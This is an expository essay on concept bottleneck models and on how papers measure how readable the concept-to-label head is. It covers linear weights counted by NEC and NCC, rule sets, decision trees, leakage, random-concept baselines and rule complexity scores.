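# Measuring how readable the step from concepts to labels is

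## Concept heads and what it means to read one

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and computes a score for each concept on a fixed list. Concepts are properties that people have names for, like "long bill" or "webbed feet". The model then computes a label, such as the bird's species, from those scores alone. The concept head is the part that computes the label, and many papers call it the label predictor or task predictor.

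The case for building such models depends largely on the claim that a person can read the head. Papers usually support that claim with a readability proxy, a number computed from the head without testing human subjects, such as the number of nonzero weights, the number of rules, or the depth of a tree. For most heads in use, it is still an open question whether such a number reflects what people can do with the head.

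### From input to concepts, from concepts to label

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea under this name. They write the model as f(g(x)), where x is the input, g is a large neural network that turns x into concept scores, and f is the head. One of their models grades knee arthritis from x-rays through ten concepts that radiologists also use, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another sorts bird photographs into 200 species through 112 attributes such as wing colour. The photographs come from CUB, a dataset used often in later work.

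f should be readable because its inputs are few and have names, and it can be small because the hard perceptual work (finding a bill in a mass of pixels) is done before f begins. Nobody proposes to read g, since a person can check its output by looking at the picture. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred such models, describes the usual arrangement as a high-capacity g and an f that stays simple enough to inspect. This split helps locate errors. If a model labels a living room "bedroom", g may have found a bed where there is none, or the concept scores may have been right and f combined them badly. Someone has to read f to find the fault in the second case.

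In practice the head is often harder to read than this. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for the birds, with 112 weights for each of 200 species, or 22,400 in total. For the x-rays they used a small three-layer neural network. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) note in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that the head is still often a neural network, despite the promise of interpretability. The neural network they compare against on the same bird task has about 60,000 parameters.

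### Four kinds of head

A linear head gives every concept a weight for every class, multiplies each concept's score by its weight and adds up the results. It predicts the class with the highest total or, if there is only one class to decide on, checks whether the total passes a threshold. Knab and colleagues found this to be by far the most common kind of head. The usual proxy for its readability is NEC, the average number of nonzero weights per class. A reader can see which concepts count for a class, which count against it and how strongly. How the concepts work together is harder to see, which is why Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to linear heads in *ConceptTree*. Each weight also depends on which other concepts the model includes. In an example from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending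 on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system.

A rule-set head consists of if-then rules. Each rule is an AND of conditions, such as "webbed feet present", and the label applies if at least one rule holds. Logicians call this OR of ANDs disjunctive normal form. In practice, these heads tend to include another component. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) store a "rulebook" that anyone can inspect, in which each concept is required, forbidden or irrelevant to a given rule. But a neural network uses the raw input to pick which rule to apply. The researchers prove that with three suitable rules, the network can produce any answer by choosing among them, whatever the concepts are. They therefore train the rules to resemble the concept patterns of the examples they apply to, so that the choice of rule is meaningful. *Learning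 Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (2025) instead adds a final linear layer on top of the rules, so someone who knows which rules hold for an image must still add up weights to get the label.

A decision tree tests one concept at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Wen and colleagues use one to choose a robot's next skill. Each node compares a single concept score with a threshold, so the path to any choice can be read as an AND of tests on the scene. Schwartz and colleagues grow a tree for the 200 bird species. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so they need depth 8 (256 leaves) to have a leaf for each species. Their tree can also pass a photograph to an ordinary image network instead of labeling it. When the tree labels 57% of the photographs itself, the combination matches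 the accuracy of the model with the 60,000-parameter head, but the other 43% have no readable path to a label.

The remaining kind is a neural network from which a program extracts rules. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, train a network for each class, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on few concepts. They then run it on examples, round the concept scores and the output to 0 or 1, and record the results in a truth table, which only has rows for combinations that occurred in the data. Each row with output 1 gives an AND of conditions that explains one example, and joining these rows with OR gives a formula for the whole class. In practice, they add rows in order of how many examples each covers, and stop when the formula's accuracy on held-out data no longer improves.

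In the other kinds of concept head, the weights, rules or tree that a person reads also compute the label. An extracted formula only describes the network that computes the label, and the description can be wrong. This is why researchers measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the formula and the network agree.

### One function, three forms

A toy head with three concepts and one label might classify a bird as a waterbird if it has webbed feet AND (a long bill OR a white belly). Three of the four kinds of head can express this rule directly.

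| Form | The head written out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 × webbed feet + 1 × long bill + 1 × white belly; waterbird if the total exceeds 2.5 | 3 nonzero weights |
| Rules | If webbed feet and long bill, waterbird. If webbed feet and white belly, waterbird. | 2 rules of 2 conditions each |
| Tree | Webbed feet? If no, not a waterbird. If yes: long bill? If yes, waterbird. If no: white belly? If yes, waterbird; if no, not a waterbird. | depth 3, 4 leaves |

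With each concept either present (1) or absent (0), the three agree on all eight possible birds. Webbed feet and a long bill add up to 3, which passes the threshold. Webbed feet alone give 2, as do a long bill and a white belly without webbed feet, so neither case passes.

The three heads behave identically, but their sizes are 3 weights, 2 rules (or 4 conditions) and 3 levels (or 4 leaves). These counts can't be converted into one another, because a weight is something to multiply and add, a condition is something to check, and a level of a tree is one step in a sequence. Comparing different kinds of head by their own customary counts is therefore odd, like concluding that the rule set is the most readable of the three because 2 is less than 3.

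The count can vary even within one form. A neural network that computes the same function has a truth table with three rows whose output is 1. Each row mentions all three concepts, so extracting one rule per row gives three rules with three conditions each. A standard simplification algorithm reduces them to the two short rules listed in the table without changing what the head does.

The agreement also depends on the concepts being hard, meaning 0 or 1. Most concept bottleneck models pass the head soft scores between 0 and 1. If all three concepts score 0.6, the linear total is 2.4, too low for "waterbird", but a tree or rule set that counts any score above 0.5 as present predicts "waterbird". If webbed feet scores 1 and the other two score 0.3 each, the two weak scores together raise the linear total to 2.6, enough for "waterbird", but the tree and rule set count both as absent and don't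 predict it. Someone who read the weights as the logical rule would mispredict the linear head's output for both birds.

### What a reader does with a head

"Readable" needs a task behind it. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, set people three, and each has a version for a bird with webbed feet, a short bill and a white belly:

- **Simulation**: work out the model's output from the head and the input. Which label does this bird get? (Waterbird.)
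- **Verification**: check a stated output. The model answered "waterbird"; does that follow?
- **Counterfactual question**: decide whether the output would change if one part of the input changed. What if the belly were brown? (It would change. A longer bill would make no difference.)

Some authors mean a harder task by the last of these. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask people what must change to get a desired output, so the reader has to search for a change rather than only judge one.

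The form of the head affects how much work each question takes. With the rule set, a reader can verify "waterbird" by finding one rule that holds, but verifying "not a waterbird" requires checking that every rule fails. With the tree, the reader follows one path to verify either answer. A counterfactual question about the linear head takes almost no work once the total is known, since removing the 1 for the white belly lowers the total from 3 to 2. In the tree, changing a concept that is not on the path cannot change the label. It therefore seems unlikely that any single count could rank heads for all of these tasks.

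Reading a head can mean reading all of it or only the part used for one input. Lipton's strict requirement, simulatability, is that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He separates the size of the model from the work of computing one prediction. The number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the path from root to leaf, so a tree can be far too big to take in whole but still quick to follow for one input. The bird tree has up to 256 leaves but never needs more than eight tests per input. The work also varies between inputs. In the waterbird tree, a bird without webbed feet needs only one question, and *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) shows a tree that reaches its prediction at depth 5 for one input and at depth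 10 for another.

Reading one decision and reading the whole head serve different people. Slack and colleagues imagine a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model. The attorney wants to check that the score is correct and to argue about how a small change in the client's record would have affected it, and has little use for the rest of the model. Debot and colleagues imagine a person who must approve a model before anyone uses it. This person wants a guarantee such as "never predict apple when the concept blue is active", which no number of individual decisions can establish.

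The distinction also explains why a neural-network head can pass for interpretable. Koh and colleagues let a user overwrite a concept score and watch the label change. For example, the user can check whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it did not think there was a bone spur. This works with any head because the computer calculates the new label. The user gets answers to counterfactual questions one at a time, without reading the head itself.

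Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by simulatability, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. It also uses Lipton's notion of decomposability, which requires every part of a model, including its inputs, to have an intuitive meaning. In a concept head, the inputs are scores that may not mean what their names suggest.

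This problem is called leakage, which means that concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concept names mean. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines a single concept as leaking when its score is more informative about the label (has higher mutual information with it) than the concept's true value is.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. They then trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones by those two scores. The concepts are useless for this task, so the head should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores carried information beyond their named concepts, a problem called leakage.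 The head had only two inputs, yet their names explained nothing about how it worked, so a small head isn't necessarily readable. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field worries too much about leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and some leakage then improves accuracy without spoiling interventions. That may be right about usefulness, but it does not make the names a better guide to what the head computes.

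### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim rank the ways of testing interpretability by how close they come to real use. At the top level, people do a real job with the model's help, such as doctors making diagnoses, and the researcher measures how well the job is done. The middle level consists of experiments with ordinary people on simplified tasks, such as simulation. The bottom level, which includes every readability proxy, uses a formal quantity in place of human subjects to estimate the quality of the explanation.

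They do not dismiss the bottom level, since experiments with people take time and money and need ethical approval. But they consider proxies most appropriate once somebody has validated the kind of model, or the quantity, on human subjects. They also allow proxies when a method is still too immature to test or when an experiment on people would be unethical. A paper showing that its method gives sparser models than a rival's relies on such a validation experiment having been done and having favoured sparsity. They also ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (typical examples). The same difficulty arises with the weights, rules and levels in the waterbird table.

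The condition is mostly unmet for concept heads. Knab and colleagues report that user studies "remain scarce" in this literature, and that existing ones often test whether people find the concept names meaningful, which concerns g's vocabulary more than f. The better evidence on simulation and verification comes from experiments such as those by Lage and colleagues and by Slack and colleagues, which used rule sets, trees and linear models with made-up inputs and no concept scores.

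## Counting nonzero weights in linear heads

A linear head for a large task has too many weights for anyone to read. ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, has 1,000 classes, so a model with 4,505 concepts needs about 4.5 million weights to connect every concept to every class. Researchers therefore usually train the head so that most of its weights are exactly zero, then count the nonzero ones.

### How training makes a head sparse

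Many sparse heads use a method from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021). Wong, Santurkar and Mądry replaced the last layer of ordinary image and text networks with a sparse one to make mistakes easier to trace. The inputs to that layer were unnamed features, not concepts. Researchers who build concept bottleneck models adopted both the method and the software.

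The recipe starts from finished concept scores. It rescales each concept to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data, so that the weights of different concepts are comparable. A program then looks for the weights W and the constants b (one per class) that minimise

Σᵢ CE(W·cᵢ + b, yᵢ) + λ · [ α·‖W‖₁ + (1 − α)·½·‖W‖₂² ]

For training example i, cᵢ is the list of concept scores and yᵢ is the correct label. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is large when the head gives the correct label a low probability. The part in square brackets is the elastic-net penalty, which mixes the sum of the weights' absolute values, ‖W‖₁, with the sum of their squares, ‖W‖₂². The number α sets the mix, and λ sets the penalty's strength. A common choice is α = 0.99, which makes the penalty almost entirely the sum of absolute values.

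The absolute-value term in the penalty produces the zeros. At each step the program moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, and any weight already closer to zero than that becomes exactly zero. A weight stays nonzero only if the data push it away from zero harder than the penalty pulls it back. A penalty on squares alone would shrink each weight in proportion to its size, so small weights would get smaller but almost never reach zero.

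It is not possible to tell from λ alone how many weights will be nonzero, so Wong and colleagues compute a series of heads, called the regularization path. They start with λ just large enough to keep every weight at zero, then lower it to a thousandth of that value in 100 steps, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each step starts from the previous solution, which saves time, and the full path for ImageNet takes about six hours on one graphics processor. As λ falls, more weights become nonzero. Features whose weights become nonzero early tend to be the most useful for accuracy. In the image networks they examined, these features also looked more closely related to the class.

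Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest head on the path whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. Getting an exact number of nonzero weights takes another step. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) compute 50 heads, take the one whose count is closest to their target, and then delete the smallest remaining weights until the count is right. Deleting weights this way is cruder than the rest of the procedure because it depends only on their size.

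### From 30 weights per class to a standard count

Early papers chose the level of sparsity by judgment. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built the models in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* without human labels for concepts, using the language model GPT-3 to propose the concepts and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, in place of human annotators. They set λ so that each class had 25 to 35 nonzero weights, a level they judged to keep decisions interpretable and accuracy good. Thirty weights per class is about 0.7% of the 4,505 available on ImageNet and about 14% of the 211 available on the CUB bird photographs. Accuracy fell modestly compared with the original networks, from 76.7% to 74.3% on CUB and from 76.1% to 72.0% on ImageNet.

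Other papers used other levels, or dense heads in which every weight counts. A model could then beat a rival because its concepts were better or simply because its head had more weights, and a table of accuracies could not show which. Srivastava and colleagues introduced NEC, the number of effective concepts, to make such comparisons fair. For a head with C classes and k concepts it is

NEC = (1/C) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}

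where i runs over classes, j runs over concepts, and 1{…} is 1 if the weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise. If three classes have 4, 5 and 6 nonzero weights, NEC is 5. A dense head has an NEC equal to its number of concepts, so the measure also covers models that use a short concept list instead of a sparse head (LM4CV, one such model, scores very badly under it).

For each model, Srivastava and colleagues report accuracy at NEC=5 and accuracy averaged over NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They chose five so that users could easily inspect every concept behind a decision, which is plausible but is an assumption about users. Wong and colleagues found that people guess a sparse head's output better than a dense head's, but they did not compare five weights with thirty.

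Comparing the two numbers shows how much accuracy a model loses when its head shrinks. With a ResNet-18 backbone (the pretrained image network underneath the concepts), Label-Free CBM gets 53.5% on CUB at NEC=5 and 69.1% on average. VLG-CBM, the model that Srivastava and colleagues propose, gets 75.8% on both. It seems to gain almost nothing from having more than five weights per class, though this is less reassuring than it sounds.

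Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise a practical objection in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers cannot compare finished models at a common NEC without changing how each head is trained and tuning λ until the counts match.

### Random concepts and leakage

Srivastava and colleagues had a second purpose for NEC, which was to limit leakage. Their argument starts from a theorem about meaningless concepts.

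In many of these models the concept layer is itself linear. The backbone turns an image into a list of d numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of them. Suppose that nobody trains this layer and its weights are random draws from a normal distribution, so that the k "concepts" stand for nothing. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the backbone's numbers, with weights w. The theorem states that a linear head on the random concepts can approximate it with an expected squared error of at most

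s · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where s measures how widely the backbone's numbers vary (it is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). The bound falls in a straight line as the number of concepts grows, and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as dimensions.

A backbone with two outputs, z₁ and z₂, shows why. Let random concept A be z₁ + z₂ and random concept B be z₁ − z₂. A head that computes 3z₁ + z₂ can then be written as 2A + B, and every other weighting of z₁ and z₂ also has an equivalent in A and B. Together, the two meaningless concepts preserve all the information in the backbone's output. With A alone, the head could compute only multiples of z₁ + z₂. In general, k random directions capture on average a share k/d of the squared length of w, so the factor (1 − k/d) is the average share they miss.

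The last layer of an ordinary image network is usually a linear classifier on the backbone's features. A dense head on enough random concepts can therefore reproduce the network exactly, so high accuracy is not evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Fewer concepts may be enough in practice. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random words matched carefully chosen concepts once there were about half as many concepts as dimensions. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes the same problem. In its example, a model that classifies cats may use vehicle concepts such as "body paint" or "doors".

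A sparse head should make this harder. Reproducing 3z₁ + z₂ took both A and B, and with a 512-dimensional backbone, reproducing one class exactly would generally take all 512 random concepts. A head with five weights per class has to make do with the five most useful ones. The theorem gives no bound for that case, so Srivastava and colleagues measured it. They trained sparse heads on random layers. These had at least as many concepts as the backbone had dimensions, except for CUB with CLIP, where they had half as many:

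| Dataset and backbone | Random layer, NEC=5 | Random layer, average of six levels | Label-Free CBM, NEC=5 | VLG-CBM, NEC=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CLIP | 67.6% | 77.5% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), CLIP | 29.5% | 47.2% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 39.6% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 62.0% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
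| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 73.4% | 53.51% | 75.8% |

In most rows the random layer falls well behind at NEC=5, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy at this level reflects what the concepts mean. The last row, CUB with a ResNet-18 backbone, is an exception. Random concepts reach 68.91% there, while guessing among the 200 species would give 0.5%. That accuracy is 15 points above Label-Free CBM and only 7 points below VLG-CBM.

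The backbone probably explains much of this. This ResNet-18 had already learned to classify the same bird species, so its outputs separate them well, and a few random sums of those outputs preserve a good part of that separation. CLIP was trained on general images and captions, and random concepts on top of it get only 25.4%, though some of that gap may come from having fewer concepts than dimensions. The random layer also provides 512 concepts for each class, compared with about 210 in Label-Free CBM. Whatever the reason, a cap of five weights per class does not stop leakage here, so an accuracy at NEC=5 means little without the random layer's accuracy on the same backbone for comparison.

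*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two more direct measures of leakage. The first follows the same idea as Espinosa Zarlenga's definition and measures the surplus information about the label in a concept's score. The second measures the surplus information that pairs of scores hold about each other. Both require the true concept values, which models with automatically generated concepts usually lack. NEC is appealing in large part because it doesn't need those values. The direct measures can also mislead, since one model in that paper scores close to zero only because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts.

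*Clarity* (2026) describes a related failure that counting weights would not reveal, in which a model is accurate and sparse but relies on concepts that are wrong for the image.

### Counting contributions instead of weights

De Santis and colleagues accept that sparsity helps but object to how NEC measures it, because limiting the weights per class also limits the number of concepts in the whole model. With three classes, NEC=5 allows 15 nonzero weights, so the head can use at most 15 concepts. With two classes and a single output, it can use at most 5. A model may need many concepts to cover a varied class, even if each image needs only a few. ImageNet's pineapple images, for example, include peeled fruit and plants in a field.

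Their alternative is NCC, the number of contributing concepts, which counts what matters to a decision. The contribution of concept k to class r for image i is the absolute value of the concept's score times its weight, written u. NCC sorts these contributions from largest to smallest and counts how many it takes to reach a set share τ of their total:

NCC = (1/NC) · Σᵢ Σᵣ min{ κ : u₍₁₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ τ · (u₁ + … + u_K) }

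N is the number of images, C the number of classes, K the number of concepts, and u₍₁₎ the largest contribution. De Santis and colleagues set τ to 95%.

Suppose four concepts contribute 3.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to a class. The total is 5.0, so the target is 4.75. The two largest contributions sum to only 4.5, and the third brings the sum to 4.9, so NCC for this class and image is 3, while a count of nonzero weights gives 4. If τ were 100%, all four concepts would be needed. De Santis and colleagues prove that NCC at full coverage always equals NEC, as long as no concept score is exactly zero. This assumption is safe for rescaled soft scores, but it would fail for concepts coded as 0 or 1, because an absent concept would contribute nothing.

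The difference matters most when there are few classes, as expected from their argument. On ISIC2018, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes, NEC=5 allows at most 35 concepts. Moving from NEC=5 to NCC=5 increased the number of concepts their model used from 29 to 47, out of 73, and raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.8%. On the 200 bird species, accuracy rose by about one point. NCC=5 at 95% coverage is thus a looser limit than NEC=5, so results under the two limits should not be compared directly.

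NCC also depends on the size of each weight, while NEC does not. When VLG-CBM correctly identified a bobolink in one photograph, "black v on the back" contributed 4.30 and "black and white striped head" contributed 1.94. The next three concepts contributed 0.27, 0.07 and 0.01. All five count equally towards NEC, although the first two make up about 94% of the total.

But the small contributions can change the prediction. Suppose a head with one output predicts "yes" when the total is above zero, and three concepts contribute +3.0, −2.9 and −0.2. The two largest cover 97% of the absolute total, so NCC is 2. A reader who adds only those two gets +0.1 and answers "yes", but the full total is −0.1, so the head answers "no". NCC is a reasonable measure of how long a summary of the decision has to be, but someone who wants to simulate the head also needs the remaining 5%. Showing only the largest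 contributions is even riskier when the head is not sparse, since Srivastava and colleagues found that many predictions change when only the top five weights per class remain.

### Random words at one or two concepts per decision

De Santis and colleagues then used NCC to examine VLG-CBM's results on CUB. They replaced every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and trained the model as usual. Unlike the random layer above, this model learns to detect its concepts, even though their names are nonsense.

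The accuracy came close to that of the original network (76.7%) at an NCC of only about 1.5. This was possible because of how VLG-CBM labels its training images. A language model first lists concepts for each species, and an object detector then looks for each concept only in photographs of the species it was listed for. If "bird pizza" is listed only for cardinals, every photograph labelled as containing it shows a cardinal. Learning to detect "bird pizza" is then almost the same as learning to detect cardinals, and the head needs just one weight to turn the concept into the label. By either count, this head is about as sparse as possible, but a person would learn nothing from reading it.

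With the real concept names, the model did equally well at the same sparsity. This offers a less favorable explanation for why VLG-CBM scores the same at NEC=5 as on average over all six levels. If the model has a disguised detector for each species, more weights would add little to its score.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell for both real and random names, and sparser heads again did worse than denser ones. At low NCC, real names then did only slightly better than random ones. In their own proposed model, which takes its concepts from the backbone, real names did clearly better at an NCC of 3 to 5, but most of that advantage was gone by 10. They acknowledge that controlling NCC does not eliminate leakage. A low NCC seems to help only if the concept labels did not come from the classes.

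### Negative reasons and overlapping concepts

Even when the concepts are sound, weights that count equally can differ greatly in how easy they are to read, partly because of their sign. The recipe rescales each concept to mean 0, so a concept that is weaker than average in an image gets a negative score. A negative weight turns that score into evidence for the class, which explanations usually print with the word "NOT". Srivastava and colleagues counted these negated concepts among the top five reasons for each prediction on CUB. Negated concepts made up 6,687 of 28,950 reasons (23%) for Label-Free CBM and 162 (0.6%) for VLG-CBM.

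Such reasons can be true but not very useful. De Santis and colleagues show a photograph of a great grey shrike for which the top reasons of one model, a variant of VLG-CBM, include "NOT red shoulders" and "NOT large black spider". A reader can easily confirm that the bird is not a spider, but that does not distinguish it from the other 199 species. The rescaling also makes simulation harder, because someone who can see that a bird has webbed feet still has to know how the score for that concept compares with the average before multiplying it by the weight.

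The count is also harder to interpret when concepts overlap. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the penalty on absolute values alone barely distinguishes between them, and it may keep one and set the other's weight to zero. The penalty on squares tends to bring both in at the same point on the path, as Wong and colleagues note, but at α = 0.99 it is only a small part of the total penalty. If one concept drops out, it looks irrelevant even though the model could have used it almost as well. Its weight depends on the other inputs, as in Lipton's flu example. If both stay, the count goes up by one, but the reader learns almost nothing new.

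For example, Srivastava and colleagues cut LaBo, another model with concepts written by a language model, down to NEC=5. For one photograph, two of its five reasons were "often forming flocks with other goldfinches" and the same phrase extended to "similar small birds". A third was "closely related to the goldfinch". The head meets the limit of five, but those three reasons give a reader roughly one idea, and a person couldn't check any of them in a picture of a single bird.

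Sparsity can also make a head rely too heavily on a single concept, as Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. They countered this by switching off concepts at random during training, which spreads the decision over more concepts and sometimes improved accuracy.

### One class, one decision, the whole head

NEC is an average over classes, so it can hide large differences between them. If 199 species had 4 nonzero weights each and the last had 204, NEC would still be 5. Real heads are less extreme. In VLG-CBM at NEC=5, most classes have around five nonzero weights and a few have more.

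A larger problem is that reading the weights for one class is rarely enough. The head predicts the class with the highest total, so the reader has to compare the total for "cardinal" with the totals for the other 199 classes. Simulating a 200-class head at NEC=5 can mean reading 1,000 weights, and a 1,000-class head with Label-Free CBM's 30 weights per class brings the number to 30,000. Verifying the answer "cardinal" is no easier, because the reader must check that no other species scores higher.

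How much there is to read depends on the question. For a 200-species head at NEC=5:

| Question | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Which concepts count for or against "cardinal"? | about 5 weights |
| Why "cardinal" rather than "tanager"? | about 10 weights |
| Which species does the head predict for this bird? | up to 1,000 weights |
| Which concepts can affect any prediction at all? | the whole list of concepts in use (253 in the model of De Santis and colleagues) |

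Counterfactual questions can take less work to answer. That model has 1,000 nonzero weights spread over 253 concepts, or about four per concept, so changing one concept alters only about four of the 200 totals on average. But the reader must already have all 200 totals to know whether the label changes.

NCC has the same problem. Its standard form averages over every class as well as every image, so a reader of a 200-class head at NCC=5 still faces about 1,000 contributions per image. De Santis and colleagues mention computing it for the predicted class alone, which gives the length of the explanation a user would see but leaves out the contributions to competing classes.

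Wang and Paschke try to make each label depend on fewer concepts by arranging the classes in a tree and giving each branching point its own small set of concepts. Each class then depends mainly on the concepts along its own path. But the model gives each branch a probability, multiplies the probabilities along every path, and picks the class with the highest product. A reader who follows only the most likely branch at each point will usually get the right answer but cannot be certain of it.

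The last row of the table covers the number of concepts the whole head uses, which sparsity per class barely reduces. Schrodi and colleagues counted how many concepts could influence the score of at least one class for a given image. Label-Free CBM used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts on ImageNet and nearly all of its 212 on CUB. This is unsurprising, because a thousand classes with 30 nonzero weights each give 30,000 in total, spread over 4,521 concepts, and a concept goes unused only if its weight is zero for every class. Even at NEC=5, the model of De Santis and colleagues used 2,343 of 2,648 concepts on ImageNet.

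Schrodi and colleagues add a gate in front of the head to reduce this number. The gate subtracts a learned threshold from each concept's score and sets negative results to zero, so weak concepts drop out for that image. A second penalty during training keeps the number of remaining concepts low. On ImageNet, an average of 21 concepts out of 3,000 remained per image, and accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 79.6% without the gate. On CUB, 81 of 200 remained. The gate makes a single decision much easier to follow, because the reader can ignore the weights on concepts it removed. It helps less when someone must approve the whole model, because different concepts remain for different images.

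For that person, the size of the vocabulary matters a lot. A head with 200 classes and five weights each could use 1,000 different concepts or share 50 among all the classes. NEC is 5 in both cases, but the second head has a twentieth as many names to learn and check. Zhao and colleagues propose concept-efficient accuracy, which favors shorter lists by dividing accuracy by (log_k m)^β, where m is the number of concepts, k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell all the classes apart, and β sets the penalty for extra concepts (they use 0.25). For 200 classes, k is 8, so a model with 70% accuracy scores 53% with 512 concepts and 59% with 64.

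The models they compare differ widely by this standard. Theirs uses an average of 545 concepts across eleven datasets. At the other extreme, the model from *Discover-then-Name* by Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) finds its concepts without reference to any particular task and uses all 8,192 for each one. But the formula doesn't take weights into account, so a dense head that connects all 545 concepts to every class would get the same score as an equally accurate sparse head with five weights per class.

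## Counting rules, conditions and tree depth

Rule sets and trees have no weights to count, so papers count rules, conditions, levels or leaves. These counts are less objective than they look, because the same decision can score 5 or 50 depending on how someone writes it down.

### The parts of a rule set

The waterbird rule set has two rules (webbed feet and a long bill, or webbed feet and a white belly). Each has two conditions, for a total of four conditions. A rule's length matters when checking whether that rule holds, and the total matters when reading the whole set.

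Rules overlap when an input satisfies more than one of them. Each rule covers two of the eight possible birds, and one bird (webbed feet, long bill, white belly) satisfies both. This overlap is harmless because both rules give the same label. If they gave different labels, the reader would need to know which rule takes precedence.

A default rule supplies the label when no other rule holds, as in "otherwise, not a waterbird". It adds no conditions to the total, but a reader can apply it only after checking that every other rule fails. Without it, "not a waterbird" would need two rules of its own, one for birds without webbed feet and one for birds with neither a long bill nor a white belly. Those rules add three conditions, so the same head has four conditions with a default rule and seven without.

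Without a default, the formulas for different classes can also overlap or leave cases uncovered. Both happen with the formulas that Barbiero and colleagues extracted from their entropy-based networks, where each class gets its own formula. In one run on V-Dem, a dataset about political regimes, the formula for "electoral democracy" required clean elections, elected officials and civil society participation. The formula for "not an electoral democracy" held if any of these was missing, but also if equal access to power or an equal distribution of resources was missing. A country with the first three but unequal access to power satisfies both formulas. In the formulas for MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records, a patient who has had a stroke but has no cancer and is not old satisfies neither the formula for recovery nor the one for death.

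### How a network gets a complexity score

*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of neural networks designed for rule extraction. The entropy-based network, from the same group, is closely related. The papers on both report a "complexity" for the extracted formulas, which is calculated in several steps.

The first step decides which concepts the formula may mention. In the entropy-based network, each concept j has an importance γⱼ, the sum of the absolute values of the weights leading out of it. The network converts these into relative scores, which work out to

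α̃ⱼ = exp((γⱼ − γ_max) / τ)

where γ_max is the importance of the top concept and τ, the temperature, is a setting that the researcher chooses. The top concept always scores 1, and the formula leaves out every concept that scores below 0.5. A concept whose importance is 1 below the top scores 0.82 at τ = 5 and stays, but at τ = 0.7 it scores 0.24 and drops out. Barbiero and colleagues used 5 for two of their tasks and 0.7 for the other two. A concept that drops out of the formula still reaches the network in weakened form, so the formula and the network can disagree.

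The program then rounds the scores, builds the truth table and joins its rows into a formula, as described earlier. Finally, it puts the formula into disjunctive normal form and counts.

Both papers define complexity as the number of "terms", but it is unclear what that counts. In logic, a term is an AND of conditions (*Logic for Explainable AI*, 2023), so complexity would be the number of rules. However, the caption of the entropy paper's complexity table refers to the number of terms in each minterm (an AND that mentions every concept in the truth table), which would be the number of conditions per rule.

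The results show that the complexity score is the total number of conditions. One task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is even, using ten concepts from "is a 0" to "is a 9". The printed formula has five rules with ten conditions each, and the reported complexity is 50.

The score is also an average over classes, so the entropy-based network's 3.74 on the 200 bird species means that the whole head has about 750 conditions. A reader can't name a bird just by finding a formula that holds, because formulas for different species overlap. The formula for the rhinoceros auklet requires only medium size and buff legs, and the one for the pied-billed grebe requires only medium size and a brown undertail. A medium-sized bird with buff legs and a brown undertail satisfies both.

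### Where the limit of nine comes from

Barbiero and colleagues plot the complexity of each method's formulas against their error and draw a dotted red line at a complexity of about 9. According to the caption, this is the most that laypeople can handle. As evidence, they cite three papers about human memory, none of which is about reading rules.

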